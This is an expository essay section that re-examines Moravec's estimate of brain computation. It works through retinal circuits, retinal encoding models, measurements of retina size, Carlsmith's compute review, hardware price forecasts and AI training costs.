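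Much of the evidence comes from salamanders and mice, and Gollisch and Meister expected readers to object that in primates the brain does this work instead. They replied that the primate retina is just as intricate, and that researchers had confirmed several of the new functions in it. But they said the circuits they describe cannot work at the center of the fovea, because signals from neighboring cells hardly converge there.

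### Separating an object's motion from the eye's

The eye is never still, so the whole image is always shifting slightly on the retina. A cell that responded to every movement would fire all the time. Cells sensitive to object motion avoid this by comparing motion in their patch of the image with motion in the background.

For example, a striped pattern might give four neighboring bipolar cells brightness values of 10, 50, 10 and 50. When the pattern shifts by one stripe, the values become 50, 10, 50 and 10, so the changes are +40, −40, +40 and −40. A ganglion cell that added all four changes would get zero and not detect the movement. But the synapses from the bipolar cells pass on only the positive changes, so the ganglion cell receives 40 + 40 = 80.

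Amacrine cells collect the same kind of signal from the background and use it to inhibit the bipolar cells' output. If the background shifts at the same moment, the inhibition is also 80 and cancels the excitation. If the background stays still or moves at a different moment, the signal gets through and the ganglion cell fires.

A program can imitate this circuit in a few steps. The count below assumes one bipolar cell per image point and 25 bipolar cells per ganglion cell.

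| Step | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Find the change at one point, keep it if positive, store it | 5 |
| Fetch and add the signals of 25 bipolar cells | 49 |
| Update a running total for the background | 12 |
| Scale and subtract the background, apply a threshold, store the result | 4 |
| Total | 70 |

Gollisch and Meister estimate that 10 to 100 bipolar terminals excite a typical ganglion cell, which would make the total 40 to 220 instructions. Moravec's allowance of 100 instructions per detection is within this range.

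### Keeping up with a moving object

In experiments, the wave of ganglion cell activity produced by a moving object keeps up with the object or runs along its leading edge. Photoreceptors take tens of milliseconds to respond, long enough for a well-served tennis ball to travel about two meters, so the activity would be expected to trail behind the object.

Gollisch and Meister explain this with two common features of retinal cells. A ganglion cell responds to light over an area, so an object moving toward the center of that area starts to excite the cell before it gets there. As the cell responds, it also becomes less sensitive, a process called gain control, which cuts off the later part of the response.

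A simple version of gain control divides each input by one plus the sum of the cell's earlier outputs. The table shows one cell's response as an object crosses the cell's area and reaches the center at step 3.

| Step | Input | Divisor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.23 | 0.16 |

The output peaks at step 2, one step before the input, which makes up for some of the photoreceptors' delay. The sum also has to fade over time so that the cell can respond to the next object. A program needs about six instructions to fetch the sum, fade it, add one, divide, add the new output and store the result.

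The retina's method is crude and fails for very fast or faint objects. When an object turns sharply, the activity continues straight ahead for a few tens of milliseconds before it catches up with the object. But the method adds only about six instructions to a center-surround operation that the program already performs.

### Many types of ganglion cell, but one result per fiber

Estimates of the number of ganglion cell types have risen. Gollisch and Meister counted about 17 in primates. *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features* (Roska and Meister, 2014) described 20 parallel versions of the visual scene. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) cites at least 32 types in the mouse and 23 to 32 in the macaque.

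Moravec estimated 100 instructions for each of the million optic nerve fibers. A newly discovered type changes what some of those fibers are thought to do but doesn't add more fibers, so a program doesn't need 20 or 30 times as much computation.

The common types also dominate the total. Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, note that four types, the ON and OFF forms of midget and parasol cells, make up over 95 percent of ganglion cells in the central primate retina. If those cells need 100 instructions per image and all the others need 1,000, the average is

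0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 145 instructions

That would raise the retina estimate by less than half.

Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, gives another reason to expect a modest increase. He argues that one formula, with different settings for each type of ganglion cell, explains most of the known functions:

ganglion cell's response = sum over bipolar cells of weight × N(filtered image)

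The filter compares light across space and time around each bipolar cell, and N removes or reduces negative values, as in the striped pattern above. Some functions also need a similar term for the amacrine cells. If Meister is right, a programmer doesn't need a new kind of program for every function.

The functions that depend on timing are a bigger problem for the estimate. Some salamander cells signal the content of a new image by how soon they fire, and a program that updates its results ten times a second cannot reproduce these differences in timing. Models of the retina commonly use steps of 10 milliseconds, or 100 updates a second. At that rate, even Moravec's 100 instructions per fiber come to 10^10 instructions per second for the whole retina.

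### Adapting to the light

Light levels vary by a factor of about a billion over a day, but a spiking neuron can signal a range spanning a factor of only about a hundred. The retina therefore has to adjust its sensitivity, and the photoreceptors make most of this adjustment. Ganglion cells also adapt to contrast and to repeated patterns. After exposure to horizontal bars, for example, they respond less to horizontal patterns and more to vertical ones.

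Meister told Open Philanthropy in 2019 that a model with three variables gets light adaptation about 80 percent right. He expected it to need less computing than the main path from photoreceptors to ganglion cells. If each of the 5 million cones has three variables and each variable takes five operations to update, one update of the whole retina takes

5,000,000 × 3 × 5 = 7.5 × 10^7 operations

Modeling adaptation with one update a second would add less than a tenth to Moravec's retina estimate. At 100 updates a second, adaptation alone would need 7.5 × 10^9 operations per second, more than he allowed for the entire retina.

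The faster rate may sometimes be necessary. *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks* (2024) tested models on 57 primate parasol cells, using movies with large, rapid changes in light. Adding photoreceptor adaptation improved the models' predictions. A camera that sets one exposure for the whole picture would not replace this adaptation, because the light changes differently from place to place.

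### What three neuroscientists thought would be enough

Carlsmith interviewed three retina researchers for his review. All three doubted that a program would have to simulate ion channels to reproduce the retina's output, but they differed on how close the field was to a working model.

Meister thought that simple "point neuron" models, which treat each cell as a single unit, would be enough. A program would need at most one for every cell, and probably fewer, because the retina's regular structure lets it calculate the activity of many cells together.

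In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020), Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist, suggested modeling the retina with units that each apply a linear filter (a weighted sum of their inputs) and a threshold. He thought the model would need roughly one unit for every one to three cells between the photoreceptors and the ganglion cells. He expected full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes fairly soon.

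Baccus put the number of retinal cells other than photoreceptors at around 10 million. If each has 10 to 100 inputs, and each input takes a multiplication and an addition, the cost at 100 updates a second is

10^7 units × (10 to 100) inputs × 2 operations × 100 = 2 × 10^10 to 2 × 10^11 operations per second

This is 20 to 200 times the retina estimate. Carlsmith's review for Coefficient Giving also reports a figure of at least 10^10 FLOP/s from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allowed one multiplication per synapse 12 times a second.

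E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, was the most cautious. He said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020) that the field was "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code. His laboratory had recorded about 500,000 ganglion cells and 50 billion spikes, but he thought even these data might not be enough, because nobody can test every possible image. He still believed an adequate model was possible.

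The disagreement is partly about when a model is good enough. Baccus expected most researchers to accept a model that predicts each cell's responses as well as the cell's own earlier responses do, if it also reproduces the correlations between cells. But he pointed out that a model could score well and still miss a tiger hiding in the bushes. Chichilnisky had a similar worry because nobody knows which errors a person would notice.

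### How a retinal encoding model works

A retinal encoding model is a program that predicts how ganglion cells will fire in response to images. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec, 2025) describes a public set of salamander retina recordings that several groups have used. The experimenters showed black-and-white images to the retina and recorded its response with an array of 60 electrodes. They jittered the images to imitate small eye movements and changed the scene every second. Each of the three experiments covers 9 to 27 ganglion cells and about an hour of training data.

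The model receives the last 40 frames, each 10 milliseconds long and 50 by 50 pixels in size, and predicts each cell's firing rate. The researchers start with random weights and adjust them to reduce the prediction error. A common measure of error is

error = predicted rate − recorded rate × ln(predicted rate)

The error is lowest when the prediction equals the recorded rate. For a recorded rate of 2, a prediction of 2 gives an error of 0.61, while predictions of 1 and 4 give errors of 1.00 and 1.23.

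Researchers then test the model on movies they left out of training. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The retina's own responses vary when the same movie is repeated. In these recordings, their reliability is about 0.80, which sets a practical ceiling on a model's score.

The accuracy figures from two of the interviews roughly agree, though they use different measures. Baccus said that his group's model reached 85 to 90 percent of the retina's own correlation, and Meister said that models explained about 80 percent of the variance. Variance explained is the square of correlation, and the square of 0.875, the midpoint of Baccus's range, is about 0.77.

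A good score doesn't prove that a model works as the retina does. Virgili and Marre describe a network that correctly predicted the response to an omitted flash. Its internal units suggested that the response came from a combination of different bipolar cells, but later work traced its timing to an amacrine cell. This error wouldn't matter for the retina estimate, because the functional method requires only the right output. Encoding models can also fail on kinds of images they were not trained on, which is a more serious problem.

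### From one recorded cell to a whole retina

Carlsmith based his compute estimates on two encoding models. One was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Baccus and his colleagues described it in 2019, and its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the responses of salamander cells. Baccus gave Open Philanthropy the number of operations the model performs in each 10-millisecond step.

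| Layer | Units | Weights per unit | Operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,368 | 9,000 | 187 million |
| Second | 5,408 | 968 | 10.5 million |
| Third, for each ganglion cell | 1 | 5,408 | 10,816 |

Each weight takes a multiplication and an addition. At 100 steps a second, predicting one ganglion cell takes about 2 × 10^10 operations per second, or 20 times Moravec's estimate for the whole retina. But many cells can share the first two layers, so each extra cell adds only a third-layer unit.

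| Cells sharing the network | Operations per second | Per cell | For a million cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 676 | 2.04 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 2,500 | 2.24 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^6 | 9 × 10^12 |

Carlsmith used the last row, which he rounded to 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 FLOP/s for the retina. A million ganglion cells would need 400 such networks, each covering 2,500 cells. Baccus could easily imagine a network of that size, but his experiments typically covered only 5 to 15 cells. The total varies by a factor of about 2,000 depending on how many cells share a network, and Carlsmith said he had no clear way to choose that number.

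The other model, published in 2017, was a recurrent network, which feeds its own earlier results back in as inputs. It captured about 80 percent of the explainable variance in primate cells. Carlsmith estimated that it takes 10^5 operations for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or about 10^8 per second. He assigned all of that computation to one ganglion cell because he was unsure how the network would scale, and so got 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

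### Why the models need so many operations

The convolutional network uses about 9,000 times as many operations per cell per second as Moravec allowed, even when 2,500 cells share it. It updates its predictions 100 times a second instead of ten, which accounts for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 900 comes from using roughly 90,000 operations per cell for each update, compared with Moravec's 100.

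Most of those operations are in the first layer, where each unit multiplies 225 pixels in each of 40 frames by separate weights. The separate weights let the researchers fit almost any filter without knowing its shape in advance, but once they know the shape, running the filter this way takes many more operations than necessary. Chichilnisky compared such models to approximating a cosine with a very long polynomial instead of simply using the cosine.

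A programmer could reduce the computation if each filter could be split into a pattern in space and a pattern in time. The program would apply the 225 spatial weights to the newest frame, store the result, and then apply 40 weights to the last 40 results. That takes 265 multiplications instead of 9,000. Each ganglion cell could also take input from only a nearby 11-by-11 area of units in each of the second layer's eight channels, instead of from the whole layer.

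| Operations per step for 2,500 cells | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 187 million | 5.5 million |
| Second layer | 10.5 million | 10.5 million |
| Third layer | 27 million | 4.8 million |
| Total | 224 million | 21 million |

The total for a million cells falls from 9 × 10^12 to 8 × 10^11 operations per second. Updating ten times a second would reduce it to 8 × 10^10 but lose precise timing. These reductions are hypothetical, since the compressed model might predict the cells less well. Baccus expected, though, that adding some of the retina's own nonlinear mechanisms would make his models simpler.

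Smaller models exist for simpler images. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, fitted two-stage models with only thousands of parameters to responses to random flicker. These predicted spikes 53 percent better than single-stage models. But for moving natural scenes, Virgili and Marre conclude that a network seems to need at least three layers.

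The encoding models also omit work that a full replacement for the retina would have to do. Baccus's group had hardly tested dim light or sudden changes in brightness and had not checked the correlations between cells. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* (2024) has since extended a similar three-layer network to include correlated noise.

Modeling the human retina also requires much finer input. Each pixel in the salamander experiments covered 50 micrometers of retina. At that size, only about 13 pixels would cover the 313 cones in the patch of human fovea that Kim and colleagues mapped.

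The models therefore show that about 10^13 FLOP/s may be enough to predict the retina's output under limited conditions, but they don't show that the task requires that much. The counts based on individual cells and on faster updates suggest that 10^10 to 10^11 operations per second could be enough, which is still 10 to 100 times Moravec's estimate for the retina.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

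Recent models have come closer to the limit set by the retina's own reliability. Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina*, changed the first layer of the Stanford network so that it multiplies pairs of pixel values, much as a simple motion detector does. This raised the correlation between predicted and recorded responses in salamander cells from 0.72 to 0.75, where the limit is 0.80.

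The change increases the computation needed for a filter of a given size. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three frames normally has 28 weights, including a constant. Adding a weight for every pair of values and for each value squared raises the total to 406. Azeglio and colleagues improved accuracy without adding layers, but the change doesn't bring the amount of computation closer to Moravec's figure.

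Dobek and colleagues aimed for smaller models that might run in a visual prosthesis. Their networks have about 47,000 to 60,000 parameters, compared with 227,000 to 422,000 for their version of the convolutional network. The small networks had lower correlations (0.47 to 0.57, compared with 0.57 to 0.59) because they were worse at predicting when a cell's firing would peak, although they were better at predicting the firing rate itself. Azeglio and colleagues got 0.72 from a similar convolutional design, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

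Fewer parameters don't necessarily mean fewer operations, because a convolutional network uses the same weights at many positions. Dobek and colleagues reduced the number of parameters partly by condensing the image into 32 numbers before predicting the cells' responses. That may be enough for 27 cells but not for a million, because the retina's outputs carry different information, as Meister stresses. Covering a whole retina with networks of this size would take about 37,000 of them, each processing its own part of the image.

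Taylor and colleagues trained a single layer of spiking units to predict natural movies about a tenth of a second ahead, without first fitting it to recordings. Some units came to respond to object motion, anticipate moving bars and react to omitted flashes. With an added readout fitted to recordings, the network predicted the responses of ganglion cells in macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders better than a version trained only to encode the present image.

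This supports the idea that one fairly simple set of operations can produce many of the functions missing from Moravec's list. It doesn't show that a whole retina could run on 10^9 operations per second. Taylor and colleagues worked with small patches of a scene because training larger spiking networks strains the speed and memory of digital computers.

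## 2020 to 2026: the scaling re-examined and the hardware arrives

Moravec's whole-brain estimate depends as much on the brain-to-retina volume ratio as on the retina estimate. His own retinal dimensions did not quite support the ratio of 100,000, and later measurements give a much smaller one.

### How large a human retina is

*Determination of retinal surface area* explains that researchers used to work out the retina's area from photographs, model eyes or donated tissue. Its lead author, Manbir Nagra, and her colleagues instead scanned the eyes of 73 adults with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They found a mean area of 1,363 square millimeters, give or take 160, according to City, University of London's *Researchers accurately measure surface area of the eye for first time*. That is almost 14 times Moravec's 1998 upper limit of one square centimeter, and more than four times the area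 of the disc he described in 2000.

Photographs support the larger figure. Lucente, Taloni and colleagues (2023), in *Widefield and Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging*, combined six pictures that covered nearly the whole retina and measured about 1,406 square millimeters. They also calculated an area of 1,219 from the eye's geometry, but they treated area on a sphere as proportional to angle, which it isn't. On their figures, the retina spans 242.7 degrees of a sphere with a radius of 12 millimeters. The correct formula gives

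area = 2π × 12² × (1 − cos 121.3°) = 1,375 square millimeters

This is within 1 percent of the MRI mean. The match is partly luck, because 12 millimeters is the radius of the whole eyeball and the retina lies slightly inside it.

Thickness is less certain, because the best measurements cover only the central retina. *Association of Macular Thickness With Age and Age-Related Macular Degeneration* reports averages of 277 micrometers at the center, 327 in a ring around it and 282 in the next ring out. The whole measured region is 6 millimeters across and contains 8.2 cubic millimeters of retina, so its average thickness is 290 micrometers. The rest of the retina is thinner. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's average of 160 micrometers for the whole retina.

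The table combines the MRI area with several thicknesses and divides Moravec's 1,500 cubic centimeters for the brain by the result.

| Thickness | Retina's volume in cubic centimeters | Ratio | Whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 micrometers (central retina) | 0.40 | 3,800 | 3.8 × 10^12 |
| 160 micrometers (Sarpeshkar's average) | 0.22 | 6,900 | 6.9 × 10^12 |
| 100 micrometers (Moravec, 2000, without the light detectors) | 0.14 | 11,000 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
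| 11 micrometers (needed for Moravec's ratio) | 0.015 | 100,000 | 10^14 |

The last row is impossible because a volume ratio of 100,000 would require the entire retina to be thinner than the layer of nerve fibers on its inner surface, which is 13 to 39 micrometers thick in the central region. The measurements support a ratio of about 4,000 to 11,000, which is close to the 10,000 that Moravec used in *Mind Children* and later abandoned.

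### The ratio by neurons, synapses, mass and energy

Carlsmith's review puts the brain at 4,000 to 100,000 times the retina in both mass and volume. The upper end is Moravec's figure, and the lower end comes from Sarpeshkar, who put the retina's area at 2,500 square millimeters and its mass at 0.4 grams. That area can't be right for one eye, because a sphere with a radius of 12 millimeters, roughly that of an eye, has a total surface of about 1,810 square millimeters. With the MRI area and Sarpeshkar's thickness, the retina weighs about 0.2 grams, ten times Moravec's figure of 0.02 grams.

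| Basis | Brain | Retina | Ratio | Whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, with photoreceptors | 10^11 | 10^8 | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Neurons, without photoreceptors | 10^11 | 10^7 | 10,000 | 10^13 |
| Energy use | 20 watts | 5 milliwatts | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass, Sarpeshkar | 1,500 grams | 0.4 grams | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass, Moravec | 1,500 grams | 0.02 grams | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
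| Volume, from the MRI area | 1,500 cubic cm | 0.14 to 0.40 cubic cm | 4,000 to 11,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^9 | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

The energy ratio partly depends on the others. Sarpeshkar calculated the power that the rods use in the dark by assuming that they weigh 0.2 grams, half of his figure for the retina's mass. If the retina weighs less, it probably uses less energy, which would raise the energy ratio toward the volume ratio.

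Only the synapse count supports a ratio of 100,000 or more. With 10^9 synapses among 10^8 neurons, the retina has ten synapses per neuron, a hundredth of Moravec's figure of 1,000 for the brain, which matches his scaling by volume. Synapses are a reasonable basis for scaling because a program that models neurons spends much of its time adding up their inputs. But the retinal synapse count is the least well-supported number in the table, since Carlsmith took it from Sarpeshkar and wasn't sure where Sarpeshkar got it. If the retina has 10^10 synapses, the ratio falls to between 10,000 and 100,000.

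Someone who wants to keep Moravec's 10^14 can therefore defend it by synapse count, but not by volume, the reason he gave.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a summary of the longer review, reports two ranges for the whole brain. Moravec's retina estimate gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. The retinal encoding models, at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina, give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The choice of retinal program changes the result by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, compared with up to 1,000 for the choice of brain-to-retina ratio. Measuring the computation used by a working artificial retina would improve the estimate more than a better count of synapses would.

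### Why Carlsmith prefers the mechanistic method

Carlsmith gives these ranges less weight than his mechanistic estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to replicate everything the retina does, and the retina differs from the rest of the brain. The mechanistic estimate is also very uncertain, because neuroscientists don't agree on how detailed a model of a neuron has to be. But it starts from the whole brain instead of extrapolating from the retina, and several of the experts he interviewed found its range plausible.

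Carlsmith treated the high figures from the encoding models as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range was too low, partly because Moravec's figure is so much lower. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, expected Moravec's estimates of the computation needed for robot vision to be accurate. If they are, the functions Moravec left out would have to increase the computation needed by a factor of 10,000 or more to account for the difference, which Carlsmith found surprising. He thought it more likely that the models use much more computation than the task requires.

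Overall, Carlsmith considered it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. His central figure is ten times Moravec's 10^14, but Moravec's lies well inside the mechanistic range, and Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones. The measured size of the retina better supports the 10^13 estimate in *Mind Children*, which is at the bottom of the range.

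Carlsmith's figure also differs from Moravec's in that it is only an amount of computing power that would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities. A program that succeeded at 10^13 FLOP/s would show that Moravec's 10^14 was too high as a minimum, but it would be consistent with Carlsmith's conclusion.

Carlsmith also describes two estimates based on how fast the brain moves information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain's capacity for communication looked similar to that of a V100 graphics chip, or lower. If its computing power is also similar, 10^14 FLOP/s or less would be enough, the same as Moravec's figure. The research group AI Impacts counted signals crossing synapses and compared them with a supercomputer benchmark that measures how fast a machine can follow links in a network:

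(2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second) × about 500 FLOP/s per link = 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith had not checked either calculation. The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, so Christiano's agreement with Moravec is weak evidence for Moravec's estimate.

### Learning, feedback and memory

A ratio of sizes can correct for the amount of tissue but not for differences in what the tissue does. Carlsmith considers the most important difference to be that the retina probably learns less. E.J. Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy that the brain is probably much more plastic (more changed by experience) than the retina, but he thought the difference was one of degree.

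Most of the learning models that Carlsmith considers need 1 to 10 operations each time a signal reaches a synapse. At 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second, learning alone could take 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s, or up to 100 times Moravec's estimate for the entire brain. It could take much less, because many of the changes involved in learning are slow and a program might not have to compute them at every signal.

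The retina also passes signals mostly in one direction, while the cortex has many loops that feed results back to earlier stages. Stephen Baccus thought this might be the trickiest difference between them. Feedback makes a circuit harder to understand, but it doesn't necessarily require more computation. A model neuron with 1,000 inputs needs about 2,000 operations for each update, wherever the inputs come from. The larger increase in computation comes from having more connections, which scaling by synapse count accounts for.

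Long-term memory mainly requires storage rather than speed. Moravec allowed a separate 10^14 bytes for it, which may be too little. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, storing all the connection strengths would have taken 10^16 bytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step, using extra computation to save storage.

Individual neurons may also differ, since many cortical neurons have long, branching dendrites that may do some computing before the cell fires. Beniaguev and colleagues, whose 2020 work Carlsmith discusses, trained an artificial network to predict the behavior of a detailed model of one such neuron. The network needed about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 20 times Moravec's estimate for the whole retina. Scaling up to 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The researchers regarded the size of their network as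 an upper bound, and the network predicted voltages and spikes more precisely than the brain's work may require.

None of these differences shows that cortex needs more computing than the same volume of retina, and several retina researchers were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. Meister told Open Philanthropy that the retina is not particularly simple compared with other neural circuits. Eric Drexler, who has also compared AI systems with the brain, assumed that a typical piece of brain is less active than the same volume of working retina. This is consistent with Moravec's suggestion that evolution packed the retina unusually densely.

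### A second estimate, from image recognition

By 2020 Carlsmith could also apply the functional method to the visual cortex, because artificial neural networks had become good at recognizing objects. EfficientNet-B2, for example, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and includes the right answer among its top five guesses about 95 percent of the time, roughly human performance on that test. It uses 10^9 floating-point operations per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second.

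To scale this up, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the brain does the same job, and how much more computation the network would need to do it as well as a person.

| | Share of the brain doing the job | Extra computation needed | Whole brain, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

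The low case gives 10^10 × 10 / 0.001, or 10^14, and is the only one that fits Moravec's estimate. Carlsmith called his own inputs "very made-up," and the experiments he cites show why it is hard to do better, because a piece of cortex doesn't have a single task whose computing requirements a programmer can look up. In mice, running and other movements change activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. In monkeys, researchers recorded 307 neurons in the same area and found that the picture explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half of them.

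The comparison is still useful for the retina. EfficientNet-B2 processes color images more than 200 pixels wide, and its early layers detect edges, among other things. The whole network uses about half as much computation as Baccus's encoding model uses on black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. This supports Carlsmith's suspicion that the encoding models are wasteful, although they also predict the precise timing of signals, which an image classifier doesn't have to do.

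### What happened to the hardware forecasts

In 1988, Moravec forecast that $10,000 would buy 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. He later forecast 10^14 for $1,000 by about 2030 or, in the words of the 1998 paper, "in cheap machines in the 2020s."

Carlsmith reports that in 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. It reaches that speed only on 16-bit numbers, which have about three significant digits, enough for many neural networks. On 32-bit numbers, which have about seven digits, it performs about 1.4 × 10^13 operations per second, and on 64-bit numbers about 7 × 10^12. Moravec's 1988 forecast therefore came true at the start of the period he gave, though the chip fell slightly short at 64-bit precision. In 2004, Virginia Tech had reached 10^13 operations per second with a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, which Moravec called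 a record low cost.

For the later forecast to come true, the price of computing had to fall another tenfold after 2020 for 16-bit numbers, and about seventyfold for 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. It performs about 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers and at least twice as many on 16-bit ones. Adjusted for inflation, $1,999 was worth about as much as $1,000 in 1998. Not counting the cost of the rest of the computer, the forecast had come true about five years before 2030.

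These are peak speeds, and few programs come close to them. In 1992 Moravec tried to run his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. The processors took so long to exchange data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

Moravec thought a brain-sized computer would need 100 terabytes of memory, but the V100 and the RTX 5090 have at most 32 gigabytes on board, about one three-thousandth as much. A computer can keep the rest on disk, but then it spends most of its time waiting for data. The hardware therefore meets Moravec's requirement for speed but not his requirement for memory.

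The forecasts predicted the price of arithmetic well, but their accuracy is not evidence for the brain estimate, because chips would have become just as cheap whether the brain needed 10^12 or 10^18 operations per second.

### Whether AI systems can test the estimate

Testing the whole-brain estimate would require an AI system that can do everything a person can and a count of the operations needed to run one copy. The AI systems of 2026 can write programs and solve difficult mathematical problems, so the amount of computing they use is relevant.

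A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses roughly two operations per token for each weight (adjustable number) that takes part. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion weights and produces 50 tokens a second would need

100 billion weights × 2 operations × 50 tokens per second = 10^13 operations per second

This is a tenth of Moravec's estimate. At three or four tokens a second, closer to the speed of speech, it would need less than 10^12. But to scale either figure up to the whole brain, we would have to know how much of the brain a person uses for the same work. If a person uses 10 percent, 10^13 becomes 10^14, and if they use 1 percent, it becomes 10^15. Moravec faced the same problem with the Sphinx II speech recognizer in the 1990s.

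Writing and mathematics may also be the wrong tasks for testing Moravec's estimate. He thought that most of the brain's computing power is used for perception and movement, and that people are extremely inefficient at explicit calculation. On his view, a computer could do mathematics well with far less than 10^14 operations per second, so its success would neither confirm nor refute his estimate. A robot that could see, move and learn as well as a person would be a better test.

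If such a robot ran on 10^14 operations per second, it would prove that this much computing is enough. But if programmers tried for years at that speed and failed, nobody could easily tell whether the computer was too slow or the program was bad.

### Whether software was the real bottleneck

The 1998 reviewers who doubted that faster computers would bring AI made a related point. Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, where programs had improved as computers got faster. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power limited progress in them. They had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no reason to expect faster computers to bring the same progress on those problems.

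Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He thought most intelligence was unconscious and needed trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. This concedes part of Hanson's point, since a fast computer does not supply the knowledge. Hanson asked whether progress in acquiring that knowledge would also depend on computer speed. Moravec answered that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers, but that under the conditions at the time, computing power determined the rate of progress.

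Hanson had also asked why, in that case, one shouldn't fire most AI researchers and spend the money on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out an example with 1,000 researchers who each start with a 100-MIPS computer and need 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase. If the price of computing halves every year, this takes 20 years. Giving all the computing to half of the researchers saves one year, and giving it to an eighth of them saves three. Ten researchers would have enough computing power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that they could do enough trial and error by then.

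His example undercounts the savings, because firing researchers also frees their salaries. With half of them gone, each remaining researcher could have three times as much computing instead of twice as much. But this correction brings the dates forward by a year at most. Hanson's more damaging reply was that the model needed an estimate of how many trials developing AI would take and how the rate of trials depends on people and machines. If adding people never became less efficient, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

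Duch thought speed was necessary but only a small part of the problem. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its computers could make per second, but he wrote that "not much came out of it." He thought programs also needed ways to represent knowledge, common sense, time and space, and might need a body. Moravec replied that researchers still underestimated scale. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, yet nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, and computers fell short of his estimate for the brain by a factor of a hundred million. He also thought engineers could find the programs by trial and error, since evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments.

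In the same exchange, Moravec said he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020." By then a $10,000 chip could perform 10^14 operations per second, but Carlsmith still warned that the right software might be very hard to create. Duch and Hanson were right that fast hardware alone would not be enough.

But Moravec was right that computing power could help produce the software. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program over many trials, so researchers can use computation and data to get software they wouldn't know how to write. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

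This makes training a separate and much larger requirement than the whole-brain estimate. Suppose that a program running at 10^14 operations per second could learn as efficiently as a person, and needed 30 years of experience, or about 10^9 seconds. Training it would take

10^14 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 operations

One V100 at its peak speed would need 30 years for this. A thousand of them, costing about $10 million, could do it in 12 days if the work could be divided among them. If the program needed 27 times as much experience as a person, as in the Go example, the same machines would take almost a year. Researchers would also have to repeat the training whenever they changed the design.
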